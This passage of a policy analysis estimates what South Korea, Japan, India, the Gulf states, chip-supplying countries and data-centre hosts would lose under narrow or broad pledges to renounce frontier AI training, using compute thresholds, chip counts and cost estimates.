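If each Vera Rubin chip equals four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a rough assumption, the 10,000 chips could supply about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is over ten times what a contest team could do in the same time and somewhat more than Mistral's Bruno cluster could. The leaders have much more. Huang said in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips (민, 2026, *젠슨 황 “아스트라로 AGI 시대 도래*). The new Korean chips would have about a sixth of that computing power. If the largest training run grows between threefold and fivefold in 2027, the Korean chips could supply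 only 1 or 2 per cent of its compute in 100 days.

Matching the leading Chinese open models is a more realistic aim, because Mistral got fairly close to them with 3,800 chips. The programme's organisation is less settled. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) quotes academics who doubt that South Korea should pay for both the contest and the frontier programme, since users may choose whichever model is better. The ministry says the contest's winners will focus more on industry and public services.

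### Would South Korea lose more than France?

What a narrow pledge would stop depends on the line.

| Line | Existing Korean work affected | Planned work affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Large runs by all the main developers | The frontier programme |
| 10^25 FLOP | Perhaps the largest contest runs | The frontier programme |
| 10^26 FLOP | None known | The programme's longest runs |
| A tenth of the largest run | None | Probably none |

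France would lose more existing business than South Korea. Mistral markets itself on having its own models, and a pledge could destroy a large part of the company, which is worth €21 billion. Naver is worth a similar amount, about $24 billion based on Nvidia's investment, but it earns most of its money from search, shopping and other services that a pledge would not affect. LG and SK Telecom would also survive comfortably. Upstage and Motif have fewer other businesses, but they are much smaller than Mistral.

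South Korea would lose more of its plans. Its government has budgeted $3.5 billion for frontier training, and the country has several experienced teams, so the failure of one company would not end the effort. South Korea would save most of the money if it pledged before the programme began. If it waited until 2028, it would have spent the money and would also give up whatever the programme had achieved.

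Suppose a pledge cancelled the whole programme and saved about $7 billion, half of it private. If the chance of a twelve-month cut-off is 20 per cent, as assumed for Belvora, a Korean model would have to prevent roughly $2.9 billion of damage in each month of a cut-off to justify that spending as a fallback alone. That is nearly 2 per cent of the country's monthly output, which seems high while good open-weight models are free. But the government might buy the chips anyway for other uses. The pledge would then save it little more than the $0.6 billion for data, and preventing roughly $250 million of damage a month would be enough.

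Much of the other AI spending would continue under a pledge. For example, one programme will offer free chatbots and AI agents to the whole population. It has 250 billion won to rent about 2,000 B200s and run the service, and it can use existing Korean models.

South Korea would therefore give up real frontier AI capacity under a narrow pledge at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Today it would lose somewhat less than France. It could lose more by 2028 if the chips arrive and the programme produces a good model. At 10^26, almost all of its loss would come in the future.

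A broad pledge would add little to that for now, because new data centres take so long to build in South Korea. The country could lose more later if foreign companies wanted to train at large sites there. Neither pledge passes the effect test, since the leaders would carry on as before. South Korea has far more influence over them through the memory chips it makes, which neither pledge covers.

### Japan's largest stake is in OpenAI

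SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that stake was worth about $55 billion, roughly sixteen times what the South Korean government plans to put into its frontier programme. SoftBank agreed early in 2026 to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, and it is a founding partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

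A narrow pledge by Japan would not affect SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, because OpenAI is an American company that trains mostly in the United States and SoftBank is only a minority shareholder. A broad pledge would affect it only by restricting training in Japan. Japan could therefore sign either pledge while SoftBank, its best-known technology investor, kept funding frontier development.

A rule against funding, like the one in the MIRI draft, would force SoftBank to sell its $55 billion of shares. SoftBank would receive the sale price, so Japan would not lose the full $55 billion. If the shares sold for 20 per cent less than they were worth, the loss would be $11 billion, part of which would fall on SoftBank's foreign shareholders.

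The sale itself would take no money from OpenAI, since the buyers would pay SoftBank. OpenAI would have to replace SoftBank's future investments, which might take some months. But $30 billion is less than 5 per cent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026, so a noticeable slowdown seems unlikely unless other investors were leaving too.

Because of this investment, Japan stands to lose much more from an American pledge than from its own. If the United States renounced frontier AI, SoftBank's shares in OpenAI would lose much of their value, even without a Japanese pledge. The Japanese government would therefore have a financial reason to oppose an American pledge or ask for compensation.

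### Japan's own models

Japanese developers work at a smaller scale. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, trained its 100-billion-parameter PLaMo model on 2 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter for each token, the training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the MIRI line and about an eighth of the EU's. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has built a larger model, with about 460 billion parameters, but the parameter count alone does not show how much training it received. The telecoms company NTT designed its 30-billion-parameter model, tsuzumi 2, to run on a single chip. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rated no Japanese model above Mistral's.

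The machines could support larger runs. SoftBank's cluster would reach the EU's threshold in about 32 days and California's in about ten months. The public ABCI 3.0 would take about 48 days to reach the EU's and well over a year to reach California's. SoftBank has also planned a data centre of about 150 megawatts in a former Sharp factory in Sakai. At Bruno's ratio of chips to power, it could hold about 47,000 Blackwell chips and supply 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

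The Japanese government has subsidised computing for domestic developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a new company that would train a trillion-parameter model. The plan comes to about $1.3 billion a year, less than half the projected cost of one leading training run in 2027.

Japan accounts for a large share of the investment in the Sovereign AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. That share is a poor guide to frontier training because the index also counts data centres that may never train a frontier model.

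A narrow pledge set at 10^24 FLOP would stop some existing Japanese work. At 10^25, Japan, like Germany, would mainly give up the option of training such models later, but that option is worth more to Japan because SoftBank has chips, money and a team that has already built a large model. At 10^26, Japan would lose little at present. It would lose somewhat more under a broad pledge if OpenAI or another foreign company wanted to train at Sakai or a similar site. Japan's pledge would not delay anyone near the frontier in either version, and neither version covers Japan's chip-making equipment or South Korea's memory chips.

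### India has more chips than its largest cluster suggests

E2E Networks' 1,024 chips are a small part of India's supply. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, and by late 2025 it was offering researchers and companies about 38,000 chips at subsidised prices. Private cloud companies own and host them.

Even if all 38,000 chips matched an H100 and a single developer could link them, they would supply about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, just over California's threshold. But many are weaker, and more than a dozen companies hold them, so India can use much less compute for any one training run than all 38,000 would provide.

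The Indian government's main language model project is with Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company it chose in April 2025. It promised Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, enough for at most 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger would have needed about 16 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if it used all its parameters on every token, and it uses only a fraction of them. Its training compute was almost certainly below that threshold and could be above or below MIRI's.

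The mission also supports smaller developers, including Soket AI, Gnani.ai and the university-led BharatGen. Many of the funded models are for speech and Indian languages. A narrow pledge at 10^25 FLOP would affect almost none of this work, so India would lose very little at present. A pledge at 10^24 FLOP might stop Sarvam's next model.

### What India could lose later

A pledge would hurt India mainly by limiting what it could build later. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, those for a 10^25 run will cost about $18 million in four years. A mid-sized Indian company could then afford such a run, but a permanent pledge would still ban it. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to keep their options open when they cannot tell which strategy will work, and a permanent pledge would remove one of those options.

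Private data-centre plans are much larger than the public programme. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion, five-year investment in a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. The Indian conglomerate Reliance plans a gigawatt-scale site at Jamnagar, in the west. At Bruno's ratio of chips to power, one gigawatt would run about 314,000 Blackwell chips and supply 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, as much as the extrapolated largest training run of 2026. By the time such a site is full, the largest run will probably be several times bigger.

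A narrow pledge would cover Reliance's site if Reliance or another Indian company trained there, but not Google's site. A broad pledge would cover both. India would lose only the income that depended on training, which may be modest, since the sites could still run finished models for a huge number of Indian users. No foreign developer seems to depend on a nearly finished Indian site, so India fails the effect test under both pledges for now.

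India's public position makes a unilateral pledge to renounce frontier AI hard to justify. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which he co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi a year later and again made wide access to AI resources a priority. In November 2026 it joined the American-led declaration on AI supply chains.

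None of this is a formal answer to a renunciation proposal. But if India stopped while the United States and China continued, the treaty would formalize the division between AI haves and have-nots that Winter-Levy expects if access to the best models tightens. India would have less reason to object if those two countries accepted the same limits. It could also ask for supervised computing, which MIRI wants rich members to provide to poorer ones, and for a date by which members must review the line. A review after five years would spare India much of the future loss, because members could reopen the question before most of India's gigawatt plans had produced a developer able to use them.

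## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have far more money for AI than most middle powers. Both are spending oil wealth on very large data centres and importing American chips for them on terms set by the US government. They expect foreign companies to be among the main users of these centres. Neither country has a developer near the frontier. A narrow pledge would therefore affect them much less than a broad one.

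The evidence is mixed on whether cheap electricity explains the building boom, as people often claim. An opinion column in The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), credits the Emirates with abundant, low-cost power. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites a researcher who finds that energy costs more there than in the United States and that skilled workers are scarce. Speed is a better-supported advantage. State-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, which is consistent with the siting study's estimate that an Emirati data centre opens sooner than an American one. Epoch AI also suggests that AI companies plan sites in the Gulf to win over investors there.

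### What is running in Abu Dhabi

Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5 gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi, in May 2025. The project is led by G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners.

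Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes the Emirati ambassador to Washington as saying that the first chips had arrived by May 2026. In June officials promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year (Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)), but in September Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gave the older figure of 200 megawatts. According to The National, it was still unclear in late October how far the first phase had got. It seems safest to count the first 200 megawatts as being installed and the rest as planned.

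The table converts power into chips at the ratio of Mistral's Bruno cluster and assumes that each chip equals 2.3 H100s.

| Part of the campus | Power | Chips | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, due in 2026 | 200 MW | 63,000 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 314,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 1.6 million | 1.2 × 10^28 |

Even the first stage of the campus could exceed every threshold considered so far, including a tenth of the extrapolated largest training run of 2026. The complete first phase could match that run. The campus also put the Emirates second in the inflated ranking of national compute.

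The campus's cost is less clear than its size. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister, said it would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Reuters reports $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which is more plausible because, at $30,000 a chip, the chips alone for 5 gigawatts would cost about $47 billion.

The power also has to come from new plants. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025, and the whole campus would use up to a quarter of national consumption. The National lists two projects that would help. One is a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply a steady gigawatt from 2027, and the other is a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres.

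### Who can get American chips

American companies used to need a licence to ship advanced chips to the Emirates, even for their own data centres there. A US rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), removed that requirement for a short list of recipients from 10 July 2026.

| Recipient in the Emirates | Chips without a licence? | Condition |
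|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes | State-owned companies, contractors and grantees do not qualify |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | Until 6 April 2027 | They must become US companies by then or apply again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | No expiry date |
| Everyone else | No | They need a licence or a place on the list |

Anthropic is not on the list, though it could presumably rent chips from Amazon or Google. The country's two best-known research developers, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, are not on it either. They could get chips without a licence only if they count as government agencies, which is uncertain.

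The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what it means to "become US companies". Emirati officials have indicated that G42, the country's main AI company, plans to be mostly owned by American investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times. By selling shares, G42 could therefore be covered by an American pledge instead of a narrow Emirati one.

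The terms may not last. The Commerce Department cited Emirati support in the war against Iran as one reason for them, and a later administration could withdraw them. Some critics doubt that the Emirates can keep a data centre secure. Others object to Sheikh Tahnoun's investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency company, although the White House denies any conflict of interest.

Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so its companies still depend on individual approvals. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no Middle Eastern state besides the UAE has it.

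### The war and the redesign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters. The damaged centres were not AI data centres, but in April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its supposed location. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

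Reuters' sources said that the Emirates would probably spread the later phases over several sites around the country. Officials were considering putting some of the sites underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, with air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase would stay where it was, with extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to final or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

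Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, according to The National. A network of smaller sites is therefore less useful for frontier training than one campus, though it can serve users almost as well. If the redesign goes ahead, the Emirates would lose less by pledging not to do such training.

In April, Epoch AI rated the risk of disruption to Gulf data centres as medium to high and the risk to Gulf investment in AI as high. Its analyst, who stressed that he was no expert on war, reasoned that lost oil and gas exports would leave the Gulf funds with less to invest. He thought disrupted or cancelled Gulf sites could matter quite a lot. But he doubted the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres, since it has only about 2 per cent of world GDP.

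The danger continued after the spring fighting. On 10 October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference to next year, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The same month, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the war resumed. Yet companies have kept signing deals. So far the war seems to have changed the design of Gulf projects more than their number, though investors may be slow to cancel.

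### Emirati models

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models, and the university makes the K2 series. The table's training compute figures for these models are estimates based on six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
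| Falcon-H1 (2025) | Technology Innovation Institute | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 (2025) | Mohamed bin Zayed University | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 |

All three are above the MIRI line and below the EU's. Between 2023 and 2025, Falcon's developers got better results from a much smaller model but used about the same amount of compute, while the largest training runs elsewhere grew many times over.

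G42's best-known model is Jais, which works in Arabic and English. The company trained early versions on a supercomputer in California, so a pledge limited to Emirati territory would not have affected them. The university built its first version of K2 Think, a reasoning model, by adapting an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cabral describes Jais and K2 Think as signs that the Emirates can compete, and quotes Al Olama as saying that the country exports its models to states that cannot build their own.

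They are good models for their size but not close to the frontier. Even Mistral's Large 4, the top-rated model from outside the United States and China in October 2026, was well behind the leaders.

A narrow pledge with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP or higher would therefore take little from the Emirates at present. They would give up the option of a larger programme later, which is worth more to them than to most states because they have the money and G42 can buy chips freely, at least until April, though researchers would be harder to find. A threshold of 10^24 would stop the next large Falcon or K2 model.

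### How many chips Humain has

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. In November 2025, Humain announced a plan to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in the United States, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Washington approved only 35,000 Blackwell chips and that Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years.

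Humain received its first shipment soon afterwards but did not say how many chips were in it. By September 2026 the company had a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and a separate system on AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Neither seems to have a public chip total. In July, Air Street Press still counted the 600,000 among projects that were only announced or being installed.

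The latest Nvidia agreement, from October, is easier to check because it gives dates. It covers about 27,000 chips.

| Batch | Chips | Power | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 chips for Humain's cloud | 6,000 | 14 MW | Late 2026 |
| Vera Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer | about 15,000 | 50 MW | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin chips for Humain's cloud | about 6,000 | 20 MW | July or August 2027 |

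The two Vera Rubin batches still depend on final agreements. Even if both arrive, the 84 megawatts would be about 5 per cent of the 1.7 gigawatts that Humain wants in 2027, a target reported in EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Humain wants to rely less on its shareholders' money and is seeking $2.5 billion for a domestic data-centre fund.

If all 35,000 approved chips ran in one cluster, they could supply about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than double what Bruno can supply and slightly more than a tenth of the extrapolated largest run of 2026. On hardware alone, Saudi Arabia might soon be ahead of France. But Humain rents its chips to many customers and has no developer comparable to Mistral.

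Humain's own language model, ALLaM, is the basis of an Arabic chatbot. The version Humain launched in 2025 has 34 billion parameters, and the company planned to use Nvidia's open models to help train the chatbot. Humain has also agreed to develop sovereign AI with Mistral, which suggests it doesn't expect to do everything itself. The oil company Aramco did the largest known Saudi training run, and its model may have narrowly crossed the EU's threshold.

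A narrow pledge at 10^25 FLOP might therefore stop Aramco from training a successor, but it would leave nearly all of Humain's business unaffected. A pledge at 10^24 could also restrict the next version of ALLaM. At 10^26, it would stop no known Saudi project.

### Training or serving users

Both states could give up more under a broad pledge. How much more depends on what foreign companies want the chips for, and neither Stargate UAE nor Humain has published what share of its chips is for training and what share is for serving users.

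Most public statements about Abu Dhabi concern running models for users. The Emirati ambassador said the campus could serve roughly half the world's population. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. In Saudi Arabia, the American video company Luma AI said it would use the country as a centre for running its models, and Adobe is moving image and video captioning there.

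Two Saudi projects explicitly include training. xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Humain plan a site of more than 500 megawatts to train and run xAI's Grok models. Amazon plans to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, also for both training and running models. At Bruno's ratio, 500 megawatts could supply about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the compute extrapolated for the largest training run of 2026. The unnamed American customer wants its 50 megawatts for "advanced AI workloads", which could mean training or running models.

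OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users in 2025. If Stargate UAE followed the same pattern, half of its capacity, worth about $15 billion at the reported cost, would go to research and training. Under a broad pledge, those chips could still serve users, but if the owners had to accept 20 per cent less for them, they would lose about $3 billion. They would lose less if OpenAI could move its training to Texas and bring an equal amount of serving work to Abu Dhabi.

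The loss could be larger if a company wants a site only because it can both train and run models there. SpaceXAI might then cancel the whole Saudi project, not just the training half. Emirati and Saudi investors would bear more of the loss than an ordinary host would, because they are paying for many of the buildings and chips. Humain reduces this risk by finding customers before it builds. It already has a preliminary agreement with the cloud company Nebius for half of the first 100 megawatts at its planned Neom campus (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*). If Saudi Arabia pledged early, Humain could look for customers who only wanted to run finished models.

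A broad pledge would therefore probably cost the Emirates and Saudi Arabia a few billion dollars each if most projects survived, and much more if large tenants left. It would hardly slow frontier development at present. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would add only about 8 per cent to the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has larger sites in the United States.

The Emirates could come closer to passing the effect test in a year or two. A nearly finished gigawatt site with its own power would be hard to replace if American sites were waiting for grid connections. The Emirates would then be in roughly Ysmere's position, although OpenAI would still have other places to train. Also, if the largest training run grows between threefold and fivefold a year, a 100-day run on the first phase's present-day chips would be only 4 to 11 per cent of the size of the largest run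 by 2028.

### What Washington could already deny

The United States could stop either state's programme by refusing to sell it chips, so one might argue that neither has much to renounce. If Washington was about to refuse, the state would give up nothing by making the pledge.

At present, though, Washington is approving sales, so a pledge would take away something both states can expect to get. The possibility of refusal only reduces the expected loss. A 30 per cent chance that Washington would block a project anyway, for example, would reduce a $3 billion loss to an expected $2.1 billion. The reduction should be larger for Saudi Arabia because it needs separate approvals, unlike American companies in the Emirates.

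Washington also has less control over chips once they are delivered. Under the US rule of November 2026, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts using them to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That part of the rule doesn't stop G42 or Humain from training its own model, so a pledge not to do so would add a restriction that export controls do not impose. The pledge would also still apply if a later American government were more eager to sell chips.

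Without Nvidia's chips, the Gulf states would have to use most of their new electricity for other industries. The money and electricity are their own, and they could in principle use both with Chinese chips. But Huawei can barely meet demand in China, and the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology.

Their money is more useful, because they can invest it wherever the chips are. The sovereign wealth funds of the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, according to Epoch AI, and the Emirates have promised to invest in Stargate's American data centres. Neither version of the pledge would prevent such investment, so both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could renounce frontier training at home and still fund it in the United States.

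A ban on funding would close that route, but even that would probably cause only a modest delay. Epoch AI puts Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, while the world's total spending may soon exceed $1 trillion. Google and Microsoft could manage without Gulf money. OpenAI and Anthropic would have more trouble replacing it because they have no comparable profits from other businesses to pay for their chips.

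## Chip suppliers, data-centre hosts and states with nothing to give up

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply AI chips or what factories need to make them, and each could slow frontier development everywhere by refusing to sell. Either version of a renunciation pledge would leave those exports unaffected, because it covers only the development of models.

### Four suppliers that could slow everyone

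| State | Product | Share of world supply | Time to replace most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | High-end chips | about 90% | Several years |
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines | 100% | Four years at the very least, perhaps more than ten |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | about 82% | Several years |
| Japan | Photoresist | about 90% | Months for some grades, years for others |

The times are rough judgements. The Taiwanese share comes from Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* names ASML as the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on a chip. The Korean share adds together SK hynix's and Samsung's shares of revenue, using estimates for the second quarter of 2026 from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM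 Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The Japanese share is a common industry estimate for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers spread on silicon before printing a circuit.

Developers would notice a halt in chip supply from Taiwan sooner than one from anywhere else. TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9 and 5.4 per cent (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These shares include simple chips, so they understate TSMC's hold on advanced ones. According to a confidential 2022 industry report described by Mickle, many of the biggest US technology companies had enough chips to keep going for several months, and a cut-off would shrink US output by 11 per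 cent and Chinese output by 16 per cent.

TSMC is building the main substitute itself, in Arizona. Its first plant there already makes chips for Nvidia, and the second should reach volume production in late 2027. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026) reports that all ten planned plants, when finished, will hold about 30 per cent of the company's most advanced capacity. Even so, the United States would produce only about 10 per cent of the world's chips in 2030, according to Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. The Arizona plants also weaken Taiwan's threat a little, since Washington could try to keep them running against Taipei's wishes.

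A Dutch refusal would take effect much more slowly. Machines that ASML has already sold would keep printing chips as long as they had parts and servicing, so the refusal would mainly stop factories from expanding. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that long dominated lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market.

China is trying to build its own EUV machines, and its scientists finished a prototype that generates EUV light in early 2025. The official target for producing working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic (Jacobs, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks a machine fit for mass production is unlikely within ten years. In October a Shanghai start-up promised a commercial EUV light source in three to five years,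 though its prototype performs far below what factories need (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

China has had more success with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. A state-owned company planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Chipmakers can print finer circuits with these machines by printing the same layer several times, at a higher cost. Since China already cannot buy EUV machines, a Dutch refusal to sell them to anyone would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones.

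South Korea's position in memory is nearly as strong. To replace SK hynix and Samsung, Micron, the only other large producer, would have to make more than five times as much high-bandwidth memory as it does now. The bank UBS expects SK hynix to expand its capacity by about 17 per cent in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung poised to overtake SK hynix in HBM race*. At that pace, Micron would need more than ten years to replace them. It would surely build faster in an emergency, but although it is an American company, it makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, so the United States would not be guaranteed a domestic supply.

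Chinese memory is further behind. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker, had 9 per cent of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build high-bandwidth memory (The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026)). It has reached a manufacturing process that the leaders brought to market in 2019, according to Herald Business' *South Korea to lead global memory chip market through 2031* (2026).

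In July 2019, during a dispute about wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a third chipmaking material to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept producing. They found other sources of hydrogen fluoride within months, some of them domestic, and bought some advanced photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The case suggests that buyers can replace some materials faster than market shares imply, although Japan only made licences harder to get and didn't stop all sales. A complete ban would also cover silicon wafers and the machines that apply photoresist. Japanese companies supply about half of the wafers and nearly all of the machines.

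### What a supplier could offer instead of a pledge

A promise to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from frontier developers would be worth much more than a promise not to become a frontier developer, but it would also cost much more. TSMC's sales were about $40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and selling 70 EUV machines a year at $200–300 million each brings ASML $14–21 billion. If Taiwan or the Netherlands pledged only not to train models at 10^25 FLOP or above, this would stop no known training programme.

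None of the four could act freely. Taiwan relies on American arms, and American pressure led the Dutch to block EUV sales to China. The four also depend on one another and on other countries. Samsung recently ordered about 20 EUV machines for one plant, more than a quarter of ASML's yearly output, and ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Any one of these states could interrupt the supply chain, but doing so would quickly bring it into conflict with the others.

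Winter-Levy considers this kind of leverage valuable to a middle power in almost every future, and most valuable when AI most threatens that power. A government that used its leverage to stop frontier AI could no longer use it to secure access to frontier models. So it would want a lot in return for a supply commitment, or assurance that frontier models were about to disappear anyway.

MIRI says its agreement would need Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States and China, and its draft covers chip production and exports in separate articles. Those articles would impose the real limits on Taiwan and the Netherlands, and the renunciation would be a formality. Taiwan's participation would be harder to arrange because most governments do not recognise it as a state and Beijing would object to its signature. There is a precedent for getting round this, since international inspectors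 monitor Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States, although the United Nations does not list Taiwan as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Malaysia, Singapore and Norway

Host states have the opposite problem to the suppliers, because only a broad pledge would cover what the hosts contribute.

Foreign companies run much of the AI hardware outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that US companies operated 56 per cent of the non-American AI data-centre projects in its sample, measured by investment. Domestic companies operated 19 per cent, and the researchers could not identify an operator for a quarter. The sample includes planned projects, but it misses the recent boom because it ends in 2024.

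Malaysia has the most to lose of the three. Its own developers work well below the frontier, so it would lose nothing from a narrow pledge at 10^25 FLOP. But about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data centres reportedly serve the Chinese market. A 100-megawatt AI site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so 700 megawatts of such sites would earn about $17 billion a year. If a third of that came from frontier training, and a twentieth of the training revenue stayed in Malaysia as tax and wages, a broad pledge would cost the country about $280 million a year. Both shares are invented. The estimate is probably too high for today's sites, many of which do ordinary computing, but it leaves out future projects that would go elsewhere.

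Malaysia's broad pledge could also limit frontier development more than most pledges would. By the earlier estimates, chips rented abroad supply about a third of the Chinese compute suited to the most advanced training, and about three-quarters of those rented chips are in South-East Asia. The region may therefore provide about a quarter of that compute. If Malaysia refused to host training, Chinese developers would probably lose some large, well-connected clusters for a while, but they could use Malaysian chips to serve users and train on other chips, or rent in Thailand or Indonesia. The pledge would not affect the best American models.

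Two things reduce the value of such a pledge. Malaysia's government does not know who uses the chips, so it would have to make data centres disclose their customers before it could enforce the pledge. And if Washington enforces its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, Chinese companies may lose access to these clusters whatever Malaysia does.

Singapore also has about 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, but it is short of land and power and has restricted new ones since 2019, so a broad pledge would sacrifice little future growth. Its government has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. That is less than the projected cost of one leading training run in 2026, and the money has to cover much else. The country's best-known public language models, the SEA-LION series, have mostly been adaptations of foreign ones. A narrow pledge would give up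 almost nothing, unless it covered every company headquartered in Singapore, since several firms with Chinese founders have moved there.

Norway's public supercomputer for AI research, Olivia, has 304 GH200 chips, nearly the same number as the invented Quillon. They could barely pass the MIRI line in 100 days. Norway would give up nothing under a narrow pledge at any higher line, but under a broad one it could lose OpenAI as a tenant at Stargate Norway, if OpenAI wanted the site for training.

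A host's broad pledge can also duplicate another state's narrow one. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government can claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate. If the United States made a narrow pledge, OpenAI could not train a frontier model in Narvik, whatever Norway had promised. Host pledges therefore add most while the companies' home states stay outside the regime, but that is also when those companies have the most other places to train.

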